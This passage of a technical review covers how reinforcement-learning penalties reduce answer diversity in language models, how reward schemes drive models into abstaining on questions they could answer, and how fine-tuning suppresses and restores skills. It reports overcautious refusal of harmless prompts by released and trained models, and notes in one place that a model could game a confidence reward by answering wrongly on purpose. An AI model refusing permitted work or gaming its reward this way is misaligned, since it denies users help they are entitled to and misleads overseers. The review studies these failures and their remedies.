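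Nguyen and colleagues looked for such harm by training models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracking the probability of a fixed set of answers that the original model had written. The correct answers in this set became less and less likely during training. Average accuracy on four tests kept rising, but after about 300 steps the model's pass@256 fell below that of the original model and continued to fall. Between two points in training, pass@128 tended to fall most when the probability of earlier correct solutions also fell most.

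On Minerva, a test of scientific and mathematical reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. On AIME 2024, however, the same model solved slightly more problems than before when it had many attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues call the underlying pattern "winner-take-all". Problems that the model can already solve supply most of the right answers, so they influence what it learns more than problems it rarely solves. If learning from the first group makes the model less likely to solve the second, the second group soon has even less influence. A problem has no influence under GRPO when every sampled answer to it is wrong. Similarly, the policy in the attempt-or-decline model cannot learn from a reward for an action it no longer tries.

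GRPO combines rewards with penalties, so these results do not show which caused the interference. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that rewards cause much of it. Their model lost the most coverage when trained only on right answers, and lost none on the three tests when trained only on wrong answers.

### When penalties help and when they harm

The probability of the penalised answer explains much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues penalised mistakes that their models had just made, often likely ones. Mouiche and Bahi's model learned from rejected responses that could already be very unlikely. Under the rule S − π_y, penalising a likely mistake can raise the probability of every alternative, but penalising an unlikely one may raise only the probability of the model's most likely answer.

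Penalising a likely answer can still do harm if much of it is correct. In the search experiments, the first action was often what a successful response required, so penalising it damaged a useful skill. A short wrong answer that shares nothing with the right one would not carry this risk.

The outcome also depends on which alternatives gain the probability taken from wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of the MATH test problems on its first attempt, so a right answer was often among its likely alternatives. When Qwen3-8B-Base learned only from penalties, some of the probability went to irrelevant tokens instead, and Tang and colleagues think this caused the garbled text. Training on penalties alone also updates the model when all eight answers are wrong, whereas GRPO would not.

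These conditions can change during a single run. Once a model stops making its most common mistakes, a larger share of its penalties will fall on answers that are unusual or nearly right. This may be why penalties alone first improved Zhu and colleagues' models and later made them worse.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods keep the penalties but try to apply them more selectively. *ResRL*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), addresses the similarity between right and wrong answers by comparing the network's internal representation of each token in a wrong answer with those of tokens in right answers to the same problem. It penalises a token less if its representation lies mostly along the main directions in which the right answers' representations vary, and more if it lies outside them.

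With Lin and colleagues' method, Qwen3-4B averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.1% for GRPO and 52.1% for Zhu and colleagues' weighted mixture of rewards and penalties. But on one of the tests it scored 77.8%, the same as before training, while another method reached 84.7%.

Mouiche and Bahi's method almost removes the penalty on a rejected response once that response has become very unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's part of the DPO objective by a gate. In one version, the gate is 1/(1 + e^(−50(s − 0.1))), where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is about 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1, and less than 0.01 when s is close to zero.

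In the small model that had shown severe squeezing, the gate made the preferred responses' log-probability rise by 1.17 instead of falling by 11.90. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 1.42 instead of 27.55. The gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 8.48 instead of 14.45, but this growth no longer came with large drops in the probability of nearly everything else. Mouiche and Bahi tested the gate only in preference training, so its effect on GRPO is uncertain.

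Other methods are designed to keep alternative answers available. Huo and colleagues alternate reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate some of its own earlier answers, favouring unlikely ones. On one competition test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained this way reached a pass@128 of 63.3%, 10 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

Nguyen and colleagues train only on problems for which the model's most likely answer is wrong. They also change the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to a reference model, by weighting each difference by the reference model's probability instead of the trained model's. This way, an answer still counts when training has made it very rare. If an answer's probability falls from 10% to 0.01%, its term in the penalty is about 0.69, compared with about −0.0007 under the usual weighting. With both changes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a pass@256 of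 71.7% on Minerva, higher than before training, and its accuracy was slightly better than with GRPO.

### Lost diversity or avoidance

None of these studies shows a model avoiding a family of tasks. They measured whether answers were right and how varied they were, but not how often the models declined to try. They also did not continue training after removing the penalties, so they could not show whether any effect would last.

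The search experiments provide some evidence against learned avoidance of searching. The share of valid searches stayed nearly constant as the models approached collapse, even though training was penalising good searches. Some models trained with GRPO ended up making only one search per question, which might look like learned avoidance of further searches, but the study did not test whether penalties caused this.

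Nguyen and colleagues observed a change on Minerva that comes closer to an aversion, though to a method instead of a task. Their Qwen2.5-Math model could solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Code was initially more accurate on Minerva, but ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems. During training, the model gradually stopped using code on Minerva and did worse on problems where code had worked. It still attempted those problems, however, and the rewards for reasoning in language could explain the change without any lasting effect of penalties.

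A fall in pass@256 does not show that a model has lost a skill either. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt drops from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 23%. The model can still solve the problem, and it might relearn the skill from a few examples. A relearning test could show whether training suppressed the skill or erased it, but these studies did not include one.

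The rewards may also help explain the lack of avoidance. In these experiments, a model earned no more for declining to answer than for making a mistake, so it had no incentive to decline, whereas the model in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment could gain by declining.

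## Language models that learn to abstain or refuse

Developers who want a model to admit ignorance can give abstaining a higher reward than a wrong answer. Che and colleagues analysed the most common reward scheme, which gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under Chow's rule, the model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), or 0.82 when λ is 4.5. But Che and colleagues proved that training with these rewards can push a model towards abstaining on everything, including questions it would almost always get right.

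### How the reward and the anchor fade together

In their analysis, the model first decides whether to answer. As in the attempt-or-decline model, the sigmoid function turns the preference for answering, v, into the probability of answering, p. If the answer has probability q of being right, answering earns an average reward of m = (1 + λ)q − λ, and the reward changes v at the rate p(1 − p)m.

Developers often add a KL penalty, or KL anchor, which should pull the model back towards a reference model, usually a copy saved before this training. With an anchor of strength β, and a reference model whose preference for answering is v₀, the two forces combine to give

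dv/dt = p(1 − p)[m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the reward's pull and the anchor's. Suppose the reference model answers 88% of questions, so v₀ is about 2. When the trained model answers half of them, the anchor's upward pull on v is 0.5β. When it answers one in a thousand, v is more than four times as far from v₀, but the pull is about 0.009β, or 56 times weaker.

The anchor doesn't penalize total abstention much either, because its usual weighting hardly counts answers that the model no longer gives. In this example, the penalty for abstaining on everything is 2.1β, or about 0.02 points of reward if β is 0.01. An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its choices, fades in the same way. The weighting that Nguyen and colleagues used to preserve rare answers would work better, because the model would then keep answering at a rate roughly proportional to β.

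### Why the collapse needs shared parameters

In the policies that Che and colleagues analysed, a model collapses into abstaining even on easy questions only if its gradients fade and three other conditions hold. Answering every question must lose score on average, the model must be able to abstain during training, and all questions must share a bounded readout. The readout is the part of the model that turns its internal signal about a question into a preference for answering.

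Suppose four-fifths of the questions are hard, and the model would be right on 25% of them, while the rest are easy, and it would be right on 95%. With λ = 4.5, answering earns an average of about −3.1 on a hard question, 0.7 on an easy one, and −2.4 overall. If every question had its own v, each v would settle at v₀ + m/β, where the bracket in the equation is zero. With β = 0.01, that is about −311 for the hard questions and 75 for the easy ones, so the model would decline the hard questions and answer the easy ones, as Chow's rule requires.

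In the analysis, easy and hard questions share a readout, v = c₀ + c₁f, where c₀ is the same for every question and f is a signal between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the model is to be right. If the model cannot yet tell the two kinds apart, lowering c₀ is the quickest way to reduce its losses, and this suppresses answers to both. To recover, the model must make c₁ large enough for the signal to outweigh c₀, but the gradient for c₁ has also faded. Recovery time grows exponentially with the required size of c₁.

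The average reward starts negative and rises towards zero, with the remaining loss shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to training time. A developer who tracks only the reward would see steady improvement while the model gradually stops answering.

In a simulation using questions with an average accuracy of 55%, a penalty of 4.5 made the policy abstain on every question, even though the signal was good enough for an ideal policy to answer 47% of them. A penalty of 1 did not cause this collapse, because the threshold for answering was then 50% and answering every question had a positive expected reward. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar finding from language-model training, in which excessive abstention was temporary under one penalty but became universal under a harsher one.

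GRPO distorts the rule further once answers become rare. A group with one answer and seven abstentions contains only two different rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation again removes the effect of the penalty's size. The answer's advantage is 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, so the effective penalty is 1 and the threshold falls to 50%. If the model would be right 60% of the time, GRPO trains it to answer more often, although each answer loses an average of 1.2 points when λ is 4.5. The intended penalty takes effect again as answers become more common, so on such questions the model settles at about one answer per group. Discarding groups that contain only abstentions and sampling new ones does not prevent the collapse, because the extra samples needed cancel out the gain from more informative updates.

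### Experiments at two model sizes

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They built the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. Of the trivia questions, 80% were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. Within ten steps, the smaller model almost stopped answering easy questions, although it was still able to. This happened in all three runs, and by step 8,000 the median probability of answering was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer at several points in training, at least 432 of the 500 test questions in each run stayed reliably above the 82% threshold.

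At the end of training, the gradient from the reward was zero on a fixed batch of questions, and the gradient from the KL anchor was less than a billionth. In a control run without the reward signal from hard questions, the reward gradient at the same step was 108. At the median probability, the collapsed model would answer an easy question at most about once in 60,000 samples. If a developer had reduced the penalty at that point, the model would have produced almost no answers from which to learn about the change.

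Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only about half of the questions it was able to answer when it had the option to abstain. Under the penalty, its median probability of answering fell sharply by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 at some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943, with the penalty still in force. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model was probably still declining a substantial minority of the easy questions. The control model was answering almost all of them by step 10.

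This late recovery shows that the avoidance was not permanent, but the evidence comes from a single run. Stopping at step 6,000 would have left a model that hardly answered anything. In both models, a single token determined whether the model answered, so the result may not carry over to models that write out their refusals.

Language models may often lose points overall by answering every question. Che and colleagues examined a 2025 leaderboard that gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. At its launch, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. If a model answers whenever its confidence passes a sharp threshold, a negative score means that training with the same scoring rule would at first make it answer less.

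### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, c, between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold when they deploy the model, and the system shows "I don't know" whenever c is below it. The reward for the report is 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, this reward changes with c at the rate 2(q − c), where q is the true chance of being right. This rate is zero only when c equals q, and no factor like p(1 − p) reduces it.

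Rewarding honest confidence alone would create a different problem, because a model could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 earns an average of 0.79 points, but it could earn a full point by always giving a wrong answer and reporting 0. Che and colleagues added 2 points for each right answer so that greater accuracy earns more at every level.

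In three runs with the smaller model, the share of easy questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In one run with the larger model, these figures reached 98% and 94%. The researchers read the confidence from the network's internal state with a simple added layer, so they did not test whether a model could learn to express it reliably in words.

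This design also lets the developer adjust to a new penalty without retraining the model. If the penalty for errors falls from 4.5 to 1, the developer can lower the threshold from 82% to 50%. But the reward must vary with the model's reported confidence at every level. In a simulation where the score was constant below the threshold, the model's confidence got stuck below it.

### Changing the reward for abstaining

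In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions with GRPO. They kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy at which answering pays | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
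|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of questions when it had to answer. Its abstention rate jumped once the required accuracy rose above that figure. Qwen began at 67.5%, above every threshold in the table, and never stopped answering altogether. This fits Che and colleagues' condition that answering everything must do worse than abstaining. But the test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

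A model can also learn to stop answering without any negative reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search engine, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When refusing also earned 0, the model reached 49.3% accuracy. When refusing earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% of the time, even though answering could have earned it about ten times as much. When the model first learned to imitate 5,000 good searches by a stronger model, it refused only 23.9% of the time, even with a higher refusal reward of 0.2. The risk that the model would refuse nearly every question therefore depended more on its initial success rate than on whether mistakes had a negative reward.

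### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this kind of early collapse an "abstention trap". They trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The most common groups of answers that could affect how often the model abstained contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always earns an above-average reward in such a group, so training reinforces it. Abstaining may well be the best response to that question, but the model can then start abstaining on questions it could answer. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning.

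Less extreme training still made the model too cautious. It abstained on 53.6% of the factual questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. The caution also spread to untrained tasks, affecting some much more than others. On a varied set of difficult reasoning problems, abstention rose from 2.1% to 28.1% and accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. On grade-school mathematics, abstention rose only from 0.5% to 3%, and accuracy improved slightly.

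Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by making the reward depend on whether the model could currently answer the question. If at least one response in a group was right, right answers received 1, while wrong answers and abstentions received −1. If none was right, abstentions received 1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions used a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups with no right answer had no effect. After both stages, the model answered 42.7% of the factual questions correctly and abstained on 40.6%.

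Other methods set the reward for abstaining separately for each question. Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's chance of success, p, before this training and set an initial refusal reward of 1 − p^γ, where γ controls how strongly the reward favours answering. With γ = 0.2, refusing a question with a 50% chance of success earns 0.13, while refusing one with a 5% chance earns 0.45. They then lower the reward if the model refuses more often than expected. After the initial imitation stage, this training raised the model's accuracy on the questions it answered from 55.9% to 66.2%, while its accuracy on all questions fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

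*TIAR* (2026) notes that under GRPO, a higher reward for abstaining also raises the group's average reward, so right answers receive a smaller advantage. A direct version of the method therefore gave slightly lower accuracy than fixed rewards.

### When abstention itself disappears

A model can also get stuck never abstaining. In one variation, Gao and colleagues used only the simpler reward in the first stage, and the model stopped abstaining. The second stage rewarded abstention on questions beyond the model's ability, but the model never abstained, so it never received that reward, and its final abstention rate was zero. A model trained with the second-stage reward from the start abstained on 50% of questions. When a quarter of the first-stage questions used the reward that could favour abstaining, the final rate was 47%.

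This comes close to the comparison with a second copy that would reveal a lasting aversion. Abstaining earned 0 in the first stage of training, the same as a mistake, and became worthwhile in the next, but the model with the worse history still did not abstain. However, the model was avoiding abstention rather than a family of tasks, and the first stage had not penalized abstention heavily.

Jha and colleagues saw a similar lack of exploration in mathematics. Granite almost never abstained before training, and reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining left the rate at zero. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes reasoning models that never refused. To fix this, the paper adds a second version of each wrong answer, ending in a refusal, to the training data. These added refusals serve the same purpose as forcing attempts from a model that has stopped trying.

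Teaching Granite to abstain by example had the opposite effect. Jha and colleagues first trained it to write "I don't know" for problems it had got wrong, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining. It abstained on 44.4% of test problems and solved 21.3%, for an average reward of about −0.35. The version that never abstained solved 66% and would have earned 0.32 under the same scoring. Reinforcement learning did not undo the effect of the examples within its run of at most 500 steps. The extra abstentions explain only part of the gap, because the model was also right less often when it did answer. The examples may therefore have made it worse at mathematics too.

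### A report of stacked penalties

Developers sometimes combine several small penalties. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a system that trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. Separate penalties discouraged copying the prompt, repetition, a lack of variety and empty responses. Together they could outweigh the usual positive reward of 0.1 to 0.8. The model began to repeat its prompts and other familiar text, even though one of the penalties was for copying. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and concluded that the penalties should add up to at most half the typical positive reward.

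Their account is an anecdote about one very small model. They also reworded the prompt to stop the copying, and report no experiment that changed only the penalties. They give two different figures for the original maximum, −0.85 and −2.8. An earlier run had already collapsed into nearly identical posts that gave only a headline and a link. Penalties may have caused the copying, but they report no test of the 50% rule.

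### Refusals in released models

Released models refuse some requests on safety grounds, and sometimes refuse harmless ones too. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with published weights, mostly from older generations. Refusal rates on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. How often a model refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to how often it complied with harmful ones. For example, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B both almost never complied with harmful prompts, but Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless ones and Qwen-2.5-7B only 0.8%. Rates were more similar within model families than between them, which suggests that each developer's training methods matter more than model size. Too few generations were available to confirm this statistically.

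*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it examined now answer nearly all the prompts in the classic harmless sets. High refusal rates persist in some specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time, based on 12 prompts with five attempts each. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 declined to screen 37 of 100 harmless protein-sequence items, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none.

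A task-specific aversion should produce a narrow pattern like this, but a refusal may not come from the trained policy. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models can simulate text-based environments, recorded refusals on about 41% of items for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Across the four Claude models that refused, 99.4% of refusals came from separate classifiers that block requests related to cyberattacks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* explains that a published refusal rate can combine the model's own refusals with blocks by input and output filters.

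Some models also refuse for reasons that look sensible. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and the GPT-5.4 models seemed to refuse factual questions more often when a correct answer was harder to produce. Gemini 3 Flash never refused them. None of the models refused when asked to check a proposed answer, so they were not avoiding the subject as a whole.

### Refusals learned from examples

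Even when the policy itself produces a refusal, it may have learned to do so by imitation. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses, using no rewards or penalties. When the safe responses began with a stock refusal followed by a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. For example, it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the safe responses gave only the reason, it answered 71%, and it still complied with only 2% of harmful requests on one test and 6% on another.

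Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced such mistakes to harmless wording in the harmful training requests, which the model learned to treat as a sign that it should refuse. They rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones, for instance changing a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet into a request to open one legally. Before safety training, a model with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. After being trained to imitate refusals of the original requests, it refused all the rewritten ones. Adding ordinary harmless instructions to the training data lowered the rate only to 71%. The rate was lower, at 45%, for rewritten requests that shared less with the originals.

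Xue and colleagues also trained the same model with reinforcement learning, using a rule that checked whether its responses were harmful. They trained both versions on the same kinds of harmful and ordinary requests. The table shows how often each version refused harmless prompts after training.

| Harmless prompts | Before safety training | After imitating refusals | After reinforcement learning |
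|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| General conversation | 5% | 57.2% | 6.7% |
| Prompts that resemble harmful ones | 16.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

After imitation training, refusals spread to mathematics and database queries, whereas after reinforcement learning they were mostly confined to prompts that looked harmful. The two methods also differed in other ways, including the use of a KL anchor in reinforcement learning, and the model trained with reinforcement learning complied with harmful requests somewhat more often. Still, the comparison shows that very broad refusal can arise without punishment.

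A high refusal rate in a released model is weak evidence that penalties had an effect, because training examples, rewards and separate filters can all produce refusals too. An outside tester usually sees only the combined result. A developer could learn more by turning off the filters and comparing the model with a control copy trained with a smaller penalty.

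## What later fine-tuning can undo

Developers often fine-tune a language model again after its main training, to correct a fault or adapt it to a new use. This can bring back a skill that earlier training suppressed, but it can also suppress a skill that seemed secure. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, measured both effects in the same models. Repeated imitation, without rewards or penalties, made those models fragile, so the results are not evidence that penalties cause aversions. But Sheikh ran the kind of relearning test that the studies of penalised models lack.

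### A skill that vanished and came back

Sheikh started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which could already solve 94.7% of 221 held-out competition mathematics problems. Sheikh trained several copies on correct solutions the model had written for other problems, so they had almost nothing new to learn. A drilled copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, while a once-trained copy saw 4,480 different solutions once each. A fresh-solution copy saw the drilled copy's 579 problems just as often, but almost always with a new solution. All three copies received the same number of updates.

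Sheikh then gave each copy unrelated training. The ordinary version was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written responses. Two harsher versions lasted only 20 updates but used three times the learning rate, one with the same kind of instructions and the other with puzzles whose example answers contained no reasoning. In the tests, Sheikh began each response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so even a copy that no longer reasoned without it had to start.

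| Accuracy on the test problems | Drilled | Once-trained | Fresh solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the unrelated training | 95.4% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| After one pass of instructions | 86.0% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| After the harsher instruction training | 59.3% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| After the puzzles | 22.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

The drilled and fresh-solution copies had practised the same problems, so the damage must have come from repeating the same texts. Accuracy before the unrelated training did not predict the damage. Across four sets of repeated solutions, drilled copies lost between 12.6 and 61.1 percentage points more accuracy than once-trained copies after the harsher instruction training.

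At first, the skill seemed lost. When a drilled copy stopped early or gave no final answer, Sheikh added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to eight times. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the harsher instruction training, but only 6.5% after the puzzles. By a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, these results counted as lost competence.

A little retraining reversed that conclusion. Sheikh trained the damaged copies on the original model's solutions to new problems and calculated how much of the gap they had closed after k updates:

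R_k = (a_k − a_0)/(a_ref − a_0).

Here a_0 is the damaged copy's accuracy before retraining, a_k is its accuracy after k updates, and a_ref is the once-trained copy's accuracy after the same unrelated training. The drilled copy that had fallen to 59.3% reached 84.7% after one update of 32 examples and 93.9% after five. R_5 is therefore 34.6/35.4, or 0.98. The copy that had fallen to 22.5% reached 92.8% after five updates. The same retraining changed the once-trained copy's accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

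Twenty updates on chat responses that contained reasoning but almost no mathematics worked about as well. The unrelated training had therefore suppressed the drilled copies' ability to reason through a problem but had not erased their mathematics. This also shows that a model forced to attempt a problem can start as instructed and still give up.

It is not clear why repetition made the skill fragile. The drilled copy assigned higher probability to choices that the original model already favoured, so Sheikh trained another copy once on solutions sampled with less randomness. By Sheikh's measure, this copy moved three-quarters as far from the original model as the drilled copy had, but neither of the harsher tests harmed it. Raising those probabilities therefore does not seem to be enough to make the skill fragile, although there could be a threshold between the two copies' levels.

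The quick recovery may be partly due to the training method. Sheikh used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, including those behind the original skill. The unrelated training then continued with the same adapter. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that, at a low learning rate, continuing with the same adapter erodes an earlier trained behaviour more than merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one, or training all the weights. Both the collapse and the recovery might differ if training had changed the original weights.

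The result may not extend to newly learned skills. Sheikh taught three copies of the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a length limit, a task the original model completed 0.2% of the time. The once-trained copy reached 66.3%, the fresh-solution copy 58.1% and the drilled copy 37.9%. The harsher instruction training then reduced all three to less than 0.5%. Sheikh did not report retraining them, so it is unclear whether the skill was suppressed or erased.

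### Skills learned by reinforcement or imitation

The study grew out of Sheikh's earlier comparison of skills learned by reinforcement and by imitation. Each puzzle was to combine given numbers to reach a target. Sheikh trained one model with reinforcement learning and a clone to imitate 6,400 of that model's answers, most of which the clone saw only once. Two more copies trained on 579 of the first model's answers, seeing each about eight times. All four models then had 20 updates on the puzzles without reasoning.

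The reinforcement-trained model's accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 74.7%, and the clone's from 77.9% to 75.8%. Accuracy in the two drilled copies fell from 75.5% to 6.0% and from 81.5% to 11.7%. Imitation of varied examples was therefore about as durable as reinforcement learning.

Despite its advantage over the drilled copies, the reinforcement-trained model did not reliably keep the skill. With a shorter answer-length limit, it fell from 62.2% to 21.4% after 80 updates, below the 39.3% of the model it had started from. In a second run, it was still at 53.9% after 80 updates. Reinforcement learning had also barely improved accuracy on this task, so the comparison provides little evidence about skills that depend on reinforcement learning or skills that heavy penalties suppress.

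### Other tests of suppression and erasure

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, examined what fine-tuning changed inside small networks. In one experiment, they trained a network to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b's in strings that always had one more b than a. The network could succeed by counting the a's and adding one, and it seems to have done roughly that. Removing 5 to 15 units from a network fine-tuned at a low learning rate restored much of its ability to count a's.

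Jain and colleagues call such a change a "wrapper", a small addition that alters the output of a skill the network still has. When they retrained the network to count a's, it reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a network that had only ever learned to count b's. When the original training had included more b's, the fine-tuned network needed only 100 to 1,000 steps. A higher learning rate during fine-tuning sometimes left less of the old computation intact, so fine-tuning does not always produce a wrapper.

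The researchers then took language models that wrote children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, and retrained them to include twists again. Two of the models began retraining with twists in 12% of their stories, the same as a control model whose original training had contained no twists. After 30 steps, the two models included twists in 44% and 56% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the figures were 81%, 69% and 44%, but by 3,000 steps the control's twist rate had caught up. Nearly all of the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each came from very few stories. The training error provides clearer evidence, because it fell much faster in the fine-tuned models and never fell as low in the control.

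Machine unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular information, often suppresses the information instead. Sheikh cites work by Hu and colleagues (2025), who found that information a model seemed to have unlearned came back after brief fine-tuning on loosely related data. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to restore a skill, though it is a problem when the goal is to delete something dangerous. However, a model that can recall a fact again may still decline to answer questions about it.

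Penalising text can even store information about it in a model, and later training on similar text can make that information usable. In an experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model, preference training penalised thousands of random passwords. Later training taught the model to write most of them after a special prefix, while the rest were only ever penalised. After the prefix, the model's average probability for each token of these remaining passwords rose from about 3.8% to 4.3%, or 13% above chance. The effect was small, did not appear in every model tested, and required freezing half of the network.

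### Supplying the missing attempts

The right correction depends on why a policy does badly. A policy that still has a skill but rarely attempts the task needs successful attempts to learn from, as in the attempt-or-decline model and Prasad's grid. For a language model, a developer can supply these as worked answers, as Sheikh did in the five updates that restored the drilled copies.

*Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities?* reports that training a model on another model's outputs often makes it substantially less capable. Its tentative explanation is that the model has to reason in an unfamiliar style that it uses badly. A small amount of training on unrelated data to restore the original style recovered most of the lost performance. Fine-tuning a penalised model on answers from a copy saved before the penalties would avoid this problem.

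*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that models with better scores after imitation training sometimes did substantially worse after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* suggests this can happen because the worked solutions a model imitates can contain correct steps that it would be unlikely to take when solving problems itself.

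On-policy reward can work without demonstrations, but the policy must still make some attempts or receive credit for partial progress. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They first rewarded models for writing a particular film quotation. A model that wrote it 3.5% of the time before training learned to write it almost every time, while one that started at 0.5% reached only 10%. At those starting rates, the first model would produce the quotation in about one in four groups of eight responses, and the second in about one in 26.

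The next experiment used a competition mathematics problem. Some copies of the model were first trained on the right answer, some were first trained to make it less likely, and the rest had neither treatment. A reward for partial progress gave credit for up to five intermediate steps. The table shows how often each kind of copy solved the problem in 128 attempts.

| Earlier training | Before reinforcement learning | After reward for the right answer only | After reward for partial progress |
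|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the right answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Neither | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Away from the right answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the copy trained away from the answer was rewarded for partial progress, its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it had learned some of the steps. But it never produced the right answer in the final test. The untreated copy received the same rewards and solved the problem 92% of the time.

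This is the closest of these experiments to a lasting aversion, because earlier training against an answer kept a model from giving it after it had become worthwhile. But the result concerns one answer to one problem, and 0 successes in 128 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The earlier training also directly reduced the answer's probability whether or not the model would have given it, whereas on-policy penalties act directly only on answers the model gives. Clay and colleagues report no attempt to retrain this copy on the right answer, so it is unclear whether the earlier training suppressed the knowledge or erased it.

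The KL anchor could also hinder a correction. Developers usually anchor a model to the copy that starts the new stage of training, which in this case already avoids the task. In Che and colleagues' equation, the preference for answering settles at the reference model's preference plus the average reward divided by the anchor's strength. If the reference model's preference is −6.89 and the average reward for answering is now 1, an anchor of 0.2 would stop the recovery at −1.89, where the policy answers only 13% of the time. An anchor of 0.01 would allow full recovery, though it could still be slow. Anchoring to a copy saved before the penalties would avoid the problem. Developers could also prevent a shortage of attempts by making the model answer every question during training, as Che and colleagues did when they trained their model to report its confidence.

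### When the network has become harder to train

A network that has become hard to train will not recover quickly, even with worked answers. The clearest evidence of this in language models comes from very long pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion version did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a version with half as much pre-training.

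The saved versions had also been saved at different learning rates, so Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch to remove this difference. They added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions, and the same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

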